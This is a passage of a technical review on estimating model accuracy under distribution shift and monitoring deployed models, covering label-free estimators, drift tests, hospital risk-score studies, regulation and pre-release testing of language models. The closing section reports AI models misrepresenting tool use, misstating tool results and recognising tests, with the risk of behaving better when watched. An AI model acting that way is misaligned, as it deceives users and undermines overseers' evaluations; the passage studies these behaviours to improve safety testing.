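| 26 classes of objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Garg and colleagues report that ATC's errors are two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods. This holds for many of their tests, but on the cell images ATC was hardly better than average confidence. The target images in the last two rows show kinds of animal or object that belong to a known class but were absent from the training data. ATC was still the best method there, but its average error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions about using a model.

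They also prove that ATC works in a simple case, where a classifier uses one reliable feature and one shortcut, and only the strength of the shortcut differs between source and target. But if the reliable feature also has a narrower range in the target, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Accuracy-on-the-line relates models' source and target accuracies after a probit transform, but fitting the line takes target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate it without them. Two models' agreement is the share of cases on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. Where accuracies lie on a line, the agreements between pairs of neural networks usually lie on nearly the same line:

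Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.

Researchers measure how often each pair in a set of networks agrees on the source data and on the target data, then fit a and b to these rates. To estimate a network's target accuracy, they put its source accuracy into the same equation in place of the agreement rate. If a is 0.9 and b is −0.3, a network with 90% source accuracy has an estimated target accuracy of 80%.

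A more accurate version also uses each network's own agreements on the target. For networks h and h′, with every accuracy and agreement probit-transformed, the two equations combine into

average target accuracy of h and h′ = their target agreement + a × (their average source accuracy − their source agreement).

Once a has been fitted, every term on the right-hand side is known. Each pair of networks gives one equation, and with at least three networks, least squares can estimate the accuracy of each network. The networks can be copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Estimates made with such copies were off by an average of 2.2 points on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 points on the re-collected ImageNet.

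The table compares the more accurate version with ATC. R² measures how closely the agreements follow a line, and the errors are in percentage points.

| Target data | R² for agreement | Error, agreement-on-the-line | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected ImageNet | 0.99 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 1.00 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Satellite images | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
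| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Baek and colleagues emphasise that users can check without labels whether the agreements lie on a line. A low R² is a useful warning, as the last two rows show, but a high R² is weaker evidence of a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreements lay almost perfectly on a line, but its slope was 0.84 while the slope for the accuracies was 0.77, and the estimates were off by nearly four points. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the agreement and accuracy lines generally don't match.

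Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images breaks the linear pattern. Networks with 92% to 95% accuracy on clean images ranged from 10% to 50% on noisy ones. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) restored the pattern by adapting the networks to the unlabelled noisy images before measuring agreement. With one adaptation method, the average error of the accuracy estimates fell from 12.0 to 2.3 points. This probably worked because adaptation made the shift look like a simple change of scale in the networks' features, the condition under which theory predicts a line. The improved estimate applies to the adapted network, so it is useful only to someone who will deploy that version.

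Agreement-on-the-line cannot detect a shift in which only p(y|x) changes. At the invented concept-shift hospital, the inputs have the same distribution as at the source, so every pair of models agrees exactly as often as before. The agreement rates lie exactly on the line with a = 1 and b = 0, and the method predicts no change in accuracy. Importance weighting, label-shift correction, DoC and ATC would also predict no change there.

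### Recent comparisons

Moreo compared three estimators under both covariate and label shift. For covariate shift, he trained BERT-family language models to classify reviews from one website as positive or negative, then tested them on samples that mixed in reviews from another site. For label shift, he trained four kinds of classifier on ten tabular datasets and varied the share of positive cases in the test samples. One estimator, LEAP, first estimates that share with a method designed for label shift. The table shows four results as average errors in percentage points. The first column of figures is the error from assuming that accuracy hasn't changed.

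| Test | No change | ATC | DoC | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, Yelp to Rotten Tomatoes (RoBERTa) | 11.3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| Covariate shift, Rotten Tomatoes to IMDb (RoBERTa) | 2.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Label shift, page layouts (logistic regression) | 32.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Label shift, red wines (logistic regression) | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The estimators helped when accuracy had changed a lot, but ATC more than doubled the error when it had hardly changed. LEAP was best overall under label shift and DoC under covariate shift. Moreo's version of DoC learns from validation samples built to imitate the expected shift, which gave DoC an advantage it lacked in the tests by Garg and colleagues. In Moreo's separate tests of estimating prevalence, the best methods under one kind of shift were among the worst under the other. He concludes that users need to be fairly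 sure which kind they face.

These language models choose between fixed labels. For a model that writes free text, someone would first have to define when two answers agree and how to measure confidence in an answer.

ATC, DoC and importance weighting are still standard baselines for new methods, for instance in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026). Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, testing estimators in 6,572 settings, mostly on medical images. They address a weakness of ATC and DoC with unbalanced data. Models trained on such data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one, and a single correction for all classes leaves both errors in place. Using a separate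 threshold for each predicted class lowered ATC's average error on three classification tasks from 4.4 to 3.5 points.

Li and colleagues' own tool, MOVAL, averages several estimators of this kind. Its average error was 3.1 points for accuracy, 8 for the AUC and 24 for precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. They used different combinations of estimators for different tasks, so someone with a new task still has to choose a combination. They designed the tool for changes of scanner or site, and advise checking it against a small labelled sample if the shift may be more severe.

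### Labelling a small random sample

Labelling a random sample of target cases makes it possible to estimate accuracy without assuming covariate shift, label shift or anything else about p(y|x). Because the sample comes from the target itself, its accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the target accuracy, just as accuracy on a held-out test set is for the source. The labels have to be correct, and the target distribution has to stay the same for the estimate to apply to later cases.

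A rough estimate of accuracy needs few new labels, although Garg and colleagues describe collecting them as prohibitively expensive. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 labels and 2 with 400. In the infection example, an estimate from 200 labels would fall on the correct side of the midpoint between 72% and 83% at least 95% of the time. Labelling those 200 cases would take an expert ten hours at three minutes per case.

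Labeling a random sample of a little over 100 cases gives an accuracy estimate with an average error of about 3.1 points when the model's true accuracy is 80%, the same as MOVAL's. Matching ATC's 0.8 points on ImageNet would take about 1,600 labels, but for the new kinds of animals and objects, 100 labels would give a far more accurate estimate than ATC. Without labels, though, nobody can tell whether ATC is accurate on their new cases.

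### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Meta's package uses to correct proxies, combines labels with label-free estimates. Here the proxy g is a guess at the chance that the model is right on a case, such as the model's confidence. The real outcome c is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy estimate is the average of g over all target cases plus the average of c − g over the labelled ones. If the labelled cases are a random sample of the target cases, the estimate's expected value is the true accuracy however bad the guesses are, so the method needs no assumption about the shift.

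Good guesses make the estimate more precise. With n labelled cases out of a much larger total, the standard error is approximately √(Var(c − g)/n), compared with √(Var(c)/n) for the labels alone. Suppose the infection data have undergone label shift and the guesses are the model's confidences, 75% and 87.5%. The guesses average 83%, and the correction averages −11 points, which gives the true 72%. With 200 labels, the standard error is 2.9 points instead of 3.2. Getting the same precision from labels alone would take about 250 of them. Guesses that vary a lot but have little to do with whether the model is right make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone.

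Choosing which cases to label can further reduce the number of labels needed. If the clinic labels 100 random positive tests and 100 random negative ones, and weights the two accuracies by 36% and 64%, the standard error is 1.7 points. This works because nearly all the negative predictions are right, so the clinic can estimate their accuracy precisely from a few labels.

If 5% of patients come from a distant region, a random sample of 200 includes only about ten of them. A hospital that wants to know the model's accuracy on those patients has to label extra patients from that region, then give them less weight when it calculates the overall accuracy.

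Some labels also take time to arrive, however much the hospital pays. If the model predicts death within a month, the hospital has to wait a month to know all the outcomes. Until then, it can calculate the accuracy under each kind of shift it considers plausible and report the range, which would be 72% to 83% for the infection test.

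## Drift and how it is monitored

An accuracy estimate from patients seen in March still holds in October only if the patient population, and the relation between patients' records and their outcomes, have stayed the same. Some monitoring methods test the incoming data for drift. Others measure the effect of drift on the model's errors, which requires labels.

### Sudden, gradual and seasonal drift

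Drift can happen suddenly or over years. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, an article on radiology, gives examples such as an ageing population, an epidemic and a change in a hospital's diagnostic rules.

The speed of drift determines which periods a monitor should compare. If a hospital replaces its scanner on a Monday, comparing that week with the week before will probably reveal the change. The same comparison will miss a model that loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy a week, because weekly accuracy varies by far more than that by chance. After a year, though, the model will be about five points worse. To catch slow drift, a monitor has to compare each week with a fixed reference period, such as the months in which the developers tested the model.

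A fixed reference causes needless alarms when conditions are seasonal. If it covers only the summer, the monitor will raise an alarm every winter when influenza returns. Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years avoids this, but it requires at least a year of records, and a single earlier winter may have been unusual.

### Faults and updates that imitate drift

Data can drift because the way it is recorded has changed, even if the world has not. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes an online shop whose logs show a sudden drop in page visits by younger customers. The shop may be running a campaign aimed at older customers, in which case nothing needs fixing. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, in which case the shop has to retrain the model that predicts which customers will leave. Or someone may have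 changed the format of a table, so that the logs missed visits that took place. A drift alarm on page visits would look the same in all three cases.

A mistake about the cause of drift can make an accuracy estimate badly wrong. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, used public data from a music-streaming service and a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. In one simulation they made inactive users more common. In another they imitated a failed join between two tables by setting the recorded activity of a random half of users to zero. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and the share of leavers found, without using the new labels. They did this by importance weighting, which assumes that the users really changed, and by optimal transport, which matches each current user to a labelled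 earlier one and assumes that only the records changed.

| Average error in the estimated F1 score | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both changes happened together, assuming no change gave a better estimate than either method.

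Engineers can catch many faults with simple checks on the data, such as the share of missing values, the age of the newest record and the number of rows that find no match in a join. These checks locate a fault but don't measure how much it harms the model. As Leest and colleagues point out, a failed join that empties a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating one other feature may damage it badly.

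The model can change too. Many organisations use a model that another company runs, and that company may replace it or alter its settings without telling them. Organisations can detect such changes, which input monitoring can't reveal, by running the same labelled cases through the model every week. Because the cases stay the same, any change in the answers must come from the system. For example, if 30 of 500 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy has fallen by only four points. But if the update had made the model neither better nor worse, the 40 changed answers should have split about evenly, and 30 to 10 is 3.2 standard deviations from even. Language models can also answer the same question differently on two runs, so the organisation should first measure how many answers change without an update.

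### Testing on later years before release

Developers can look for drift before release by training a model on earlier records and testing it on later ones. They choose a cut-off date, train the model using only information available by then, including outcomes, and score it separately on each later period. A model that predicts death within a month, for instance, can't be trained on patients admitted less than a month before the cut-off.

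Repeating the test with several cut-off dates helps to distinguish an ageing model from an unusual year. With records from 2016 to 2024, developers could train one model on 2016 to 2018, the next on 2017 to 2019, and so on. If every model tested on 2020 does badly, whatever its age, 2020 was probably an unusual year. If each model does worse in its third year after training than in its first, the models are probably ageing.

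The result applies only to the kinds of change that occurred in those records, not to a treatment or disease that nobody has seen yet. It is still a harder test than a random split, since the satellite models predicted child deprivation less accurately in later years.

### Degradation in 91% of model–data pairs

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran temporal tests that paired four standard kinds of regression model (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks) with 32 data sets, making 128 pairs. The models predicted flight delays at 15 American airports, next-day prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. The researchers kept only pairs with an initial R² of 0.7 to 0.9, and only data in which the outcome had no abrupt changes.

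In each simulated deployment, they picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the preceding year and measured its mean squared error (MSE). They measured it again on data from a randomly chosen number of days dT later, and calculated

relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀).

They ran 20,000 simulations and plotted the relative error against the model's age. The median was close to 1 just after training. Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 pairs as the models aged. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for about a year and then failed abruptly. In other pairs, the median error stayed fairly low but the gap between good and bad runs widened, which someone watching only the average would have missed.

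The 91% figure gives little information about how serious the degradation was. In describing the test and reporting this result, Vela and colleagues do not state how much the error must rise to count as degradation. The relative error is also hard to interpret on its own. If the outcome's variance stays the same, doubling the MSE lowers an R² of 0.9 to 0.8, but an R² of 0.7 to 0.4.

The pairs are also not a good sample of models in use, so the study is not good evidence that 91% of hospital risk scores, for example, will degrade. Airports and stocks account for 26 of the 32 data sets, and each data set appears four times. Random forests cannot predict a value above the highest in their training data, so if a stock price keeps rising, their predictions will eventually be too low.

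The same drift can make one model fail and leave another accurate, which is a good reason to monitor each model's errors as well as the data. On one data set, Vela and colleagues found that a neural network began to fail after a year while ridge regression stayed accurate. They conclude that drift in the data can't fully explain model ageing, but this goes too far. A fixed model's expected error changes only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes, so that distribution must have changed even though the outcome's graph looked steady.

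### Hospital models during the COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic changed hospitals abruptly, but it did not worsen the performance of every model. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models that predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a centre for heart disease and diabetes. The developers trained the models on data up to 2017 at the first and up to 2018 at the second, then tested them on each later year through 2021.

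The AUC did not change significantly between years for any condition at either hospital. For kidney injury at the community hospital, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Alerts did not surge during the pandemic. However, the calibration of the delirium and sepsis models shifted.

To find out whether the shift would affect treatment, the researchers compared the models' net benefit in different years:

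net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

Here TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alerts among N patients, and t is the risk at which doctors act. At a threshold of 10%, each false alert lowers the net benefit by a ninth of the amount that a correct alert raises it. The net benefit did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds that mattered.

A non-significant difference is weak evidence of stability when few patients have the condition. About 1.5% of the community hospital's 189,775 cases had sepsis, which is roughly 200 patients a year. With that few, comparing one year with another would probably miss a fall of 0.03 from an AUC of about 0.9. Some of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, whose models they tested.

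*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (2022), an earlier study by the same company, evaluated models in daily use at three German hospitals in the first half of 2021. Their average AUC at discharge was 0.942, compared with 0.948 on past records. Some individual changes were larger. For example, the AUC of one hospital's delirium model on the day of admission fell from 0.853 to 0.809. Moving the models between hospitals reduced performance much more than a few months of use did, lowering the average AUC at discharge to 0.863.

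*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* cites a case in which a sepsis model's alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic and the hospital shut the service down. A higher alert rate could mean a worse model or sicker patients, and telling which requires data on patient outcomes. Even if the alerts are correct, there may be too many for the staff to answer.

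### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Most monitors that don't use labels compare recent inputs with a reference sample. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends two-sample tests for this comparison. These tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, which lets the user set the false-alarm rate.

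The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numerical feature at a time. For every value v, it takes the share of each sample at or below v, and its statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares:

D = maxᵥ |F_reference(v) − F_new(v)|.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples using D, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. With two large samples of n cases each, D exceeds 1.36√(2/n) about 5% of the time if nothing has changed. For 1,000 patients in each sample, this threshold is 0.061. If 40% of the reference patients were aged 60 or under and 47% of the new ones are, D is at least 0.07 and the test raises an alarm. With 100 patients in each sample, the threshold is 0.19, so a D of 0.07 raises no alarm. With 100,000, the threshold is 0.006, and the test flags differences too small to matter.

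Testing features separately misses changes in how they go together. If a faulty join attaches each patient's weight to somebody else's height, both columns keep exactly the same distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can catch this because it compares whole records. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives a high score to two similar records and a low score to two different ones:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

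where x and x′ are different reference records and y and y′ are different new ones. If both samples come from one distribution, records are about as similar between the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set the threshold, the monitor shuffles all the records into two random groups many times, recalculates MMD² for each shuffle, and raises an alarm if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. Dolin and colleagues consider MMD effective for data with many features if the user chooses a suitable kernel.

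Lenders have long used a simpler measure, the population stability index (PSI). It divides a feature or a score into bins and compares the share of cases in each, pᵢ in the reference and qᵢ in the new data:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

If the shares in three bins move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the terms are 0.022, 0 and 0.041, and the PSI is 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change.

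The 0.1 threshold for the population stability index (PSI) ignores sample size. With B bins and no real change, the PSI averages roughly (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for samples of n and m cases. With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, the average is 0.18, so chance alone would often push the PSI above 0.1. With 10,000 cases in each sample, the average falls to 0.002.

*Failing Loudly* (2019), by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, was an early comparison of such tests. They altered handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in various ways, reduced each image to a smaller set of numbers and tested those for a shift. Running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of a trained classifier's output probabilities, with a correction for the number of tests, worked best overall. Such methods became a standard baseline for later monitors.

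### Monitoring the error rate

If labels arrive soon after the predictions, a monitor can track the model's error rate directly. After i cases, the drift detection method (DDM) computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min.

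If a model has made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and that is its best point so far, s_min is 0.0095 and the drift threshold is 12.8%. If its error rate then jumps to 20%, DDM will typically need about 240 more cases to declare drift. If the jump came after 10,000 cases at an error rate of 10%, DDM would need about 640 more cases, because it averages the recent errors with a longer record of low error.

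Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) detects drift by keeping a window of recent results and trying many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older part and reports a change. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length in advance.

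Repeated checks for drift make a false alarm more likely. A team that tests a fresh batch every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks.

One sequential test uses a running score to check whether the error rate is still at most 10%. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 2 after every error and by 8/9 after every correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, and at lower rates it is below 1. Because the score isn't expected to grow at these rates, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check the score after every case and raise an alarm at 20, without the repeated checks pushing the chance of a false alarm above 5%. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the alarm comes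 after about 70 cases on average.

After a long good period, the score will be close to zero, and a new fault will take much longer to raise it to 20. A related method, the CUSUM chart, keeps the score from falling below its starting value, so it detects a late change faster. However, it will eventually raise a false alarm, and users can control only how often that happens.

### False alarms and missed changes

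Monitors that test many inputs raise false alarms for the same reason as monitors that test often. If 50 independent features are each tested at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Testing each feature at 0.1% lowers that chance to about 5%, but the tests then miss more real changes because the threshold for an alarm is higher. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold rises from 0.061 to 0.087.

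Even a real change in the data may be harmless. Engineers who receive many alarms about harmless changes learn to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. In their account of production monitoring, Leest and colleagues describe drift measures as weakly correlated with loss of performance.

The opposite failure, missing a real change, is worse. A pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so tests on the inputs flag it no more often than they raise false alarms when nothing has changed. At the invented concept-shift hospital, the PSI is zero and D differs from zero only by chance.

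This would show up quickly in labeled data. In a random sample of 250 patients from that hospital, the score would predict 25 deaths but about ten would occur, a difference of more than three standard deviations.

About 250 random labelled cases are also enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% power, meaning that the test would notice such a fall four times out of five. The calculation assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level and treats the 90% as known:

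n = [(1.645√(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842√(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 252.

If the 90% baseline also came from a sample of the same size, each sample would need about 540 labelled cases. Smaller falls take more labels to detect, and a fall to 88% would need about 1,470 even with a known baseline.

Dolin and colleagues propose first testing whether the data have changed and then testing whether performance has fallen by more than an amount τ that users consider acceptable. The second test is the one that matters for patients, but a hospital that ran it only after an input test detected a change would miss a pure concept shift. Their first stage also includes a test on inputs and labels together. They also recommend looking for subgroups in which errors concentrate.

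### Detecting harmful shift without labels

A monitor that needed no labels but ignored harmless changes would solve much of the false-alarm problem. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called D3M, which uses the disagreement between a model and plausible alternatives to it. The idea is that models that fit the training data about equally well give similar answers on familiar inputs but may differ on inputs for which the training data did not determine the answer.

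D3M works in three stages.

1. The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a distribution of possible outputs for each input. The average of this distribution gives the model's normal prediction.
2. They draw many random samples of held-out source cases. For each sample, they draw several alternative sets of predictions, calculate how often each set differs from the normal predictions, and record the highest rate of disagreement.
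3. After release, the monitor does the same with a batch of unlabelled new cases. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement is above, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

The source data are no longer needed after the second stage, which is useful when privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing them.

The table shows how often D3M and four other monitors detected shifts known to reduce accuracy. Each monitor used 50 new cases and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, needs the training data and has to adjust a model for every check.

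| Monitor | Heart patients at other hospitals | Re-collected CIFAR-10 images | Tumour images from a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier trained to tell old cases from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Tests on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |

Image classifiers lose several points of accuracy on the re-collected images, but the last three monitors did little or no better there than random alarms. D3M did much better, but its results varied widely between runs. Its detection rate on heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 points.

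Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little performance in later six-month periods, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that mixed in patients of other ages, performance fell, and D3M detected the drop about as well as the other methods.

D3M assumes that the right label for each input stays the same, so it offers no protection against concept shift. This follows from the limit that Garg and colleagues proved for all label-free estimates. D3M can also fail under covariate shift if the alternatives already disagree with the model as much on source cases as on new ones. It then detects a harmful shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms, and collecting more unlabelled cases doesn't help. This failure is less likely when the model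 is more accurate.

The theory behind its alarms has a gap. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the model's error rises, some other rule that fits the source must disagree with the model more than before, provided the true rule is among those considered. An alarm is useful only if the reverse also holds, so that a rise in disagreement implies a rise in error. To show this, they assume that the source and target probabilities of any set of inputs differ by at most κ, and they require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error on the source. But a shift of at most κ can't raise the disagreement between two fixed rules by more than κ, so no real shift can meet this requirement. The evidence for trusting an alarm therefore comes from the experiments.

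### Delayed labels and altered outcomes

Labels can take months to arrive. In examples from Leest and colleagues, a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge, a company counts a subscriber as lost only after a period of inactivity, and a lender discovers a default months after making the loan. If a hospital discharges 50 eligible patients a week and the outcome is death within 30 days, it needs five weeks to collect 250 cases and another month to learn the last outcomes.

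The first labels to arrive are also a biased sample. A hospital can record a death on the day it happens, but it can't record 30-day survival until the 30 days are over. If 100 of 1,000 patients die within 30 days, at an even rate, about 33 will have died by day ten. On that day, using only completed outcomes gives a death rate of 100%, and counting everyone else as a survivor gives 3.3%. To avoid both errors, the hospital can wait until the 30 days have passed for the whole group, or compare deaths by day ten with those in earlier groups at the same point.

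Acting on a prediction can change the outcome that would have tested it. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, and doctors respond to its alerts with a treatment that halves the risk. Then 20 patients have the event instead of 40. In the records, the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two, although the alerts prevented 20 events. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, it will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. Doctors who treat only when the predicted risk is above 25% will then stop treating such patients, and the event rate will return to 40%.

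The error can also make the model look better than it is. An alert may prompt doctors to order more tests, find mild cases they would otherwise have missed and record more diagnoses. In lending, some outcomes never appear because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Hospitals can avoid this problem before release by running the model in silent mode, as in recurring local validation. Once doctors act on the alerts, hospitals have to record who received one and what treatment followed. Withholding alerts from a random group would give stronger evidence, but it may be unethical if the alerts help. Introducing the model on different wards at different times is a compromise, since the wards still waiting provide a comparison.

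### Monitoring in practice

Guidance on monitoring is still at an early stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) sorts the participants' comments and excerpts from 87 papers into six categories. The report concentrates on generative AI.

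| Category | What it checks | A difficulty reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Too little reliable data on correct answers |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system | Little research on how people and AI affect each other |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Systems that may behave differently when monitored |
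| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | No settled measures of benefit |

On functionality, participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale and how large a change should trigger a review. They also had trouble keeping up with vendors' frequent releases. Cost was another obstacle, especially where people have to check the outputs. Rao and colleagues collected opinions, so they didn't measure how common each difficulty is or test any solution. Their report suggests that many organisations lack the basics that the methods above require, such as a baseline, a threshold and a supply of labels.

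Evidence that monitoring tools work is also limited. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 academic and 57 non-academic sources. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 evaluated it offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use. Much of the evidence on generative AI came from vendors. The tools mostly automated detecting problems, and people still did much of the investigating and fixing.

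The review recommends better validation of proxies, which in monitoring means checking whether a signal such as drift rises when performance falls. An organisation can run the monitor on past months whose labels have since arrived, then count how many falls in accuracy it detected and how many of its alarms came in months when accuracy held. This resembles the test of proxy outcomes against past experiments at Meta and has the same weakness, because a few past months may include no harmful change.

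Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a monitoring plan.

### Legal duties after release

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). In the United States, the FDA has no general rule requiring makers to test AI devices for drift. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a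 device may have caused, as well as some malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have also incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires makers to gather feedback on devices in use. A draft guidance from January 2025 recommends plans for monitoring the performance of AI devices, but FDA guidance is not legally binding.

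## Test prompts as stand-ins for real use of language models

A hospital can check a risk score on last month's patients, because every input to the score is a patient record with the same fields. A general-purpose language model has no fixed population of inputs. People ask it to check a contract, write a program or explain a rash, and they ask for different things once a new model can do more. Developers therefore test it on written prompts that stand in for real use. The results apply to real use only if users ask what the testers asked and the model behaves the same way for both groups.

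### Coverage, selection and recognition

Testers can only write prompts for faults they have thought of. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, a fault OpenAI calls calculator hacking. No earlier model in the series had shown this fault, so nobody had a reason to write a test for it.

Developers also choose test prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real users' prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 29.4% of those about harassment, but in ordinary use about 0.07% of its replies were harassing. The first figure helps developers find weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to how often users will encounter them.

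Selecting hard prompts can make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose a model fails at random on one try in ten, whatever the prompt, and its developers collect the prompts on which it failed. If they run the same model on these prompts again, it will fail on only about 10% of them.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will make it look safer than it is.

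### How deployment simulation works

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI tried to avoid these problems by testing a new model on users' conversations with the previous one. The method has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
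2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search of these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and count how many replies it flags. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The graders were copies of GPT-5 with written instructions, and each judged only the last reply. The simulation stopped after one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

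The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 behaviours. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as misstating what a tool had returned.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. They then improved the simulation and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

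### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives five of the 20 results, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
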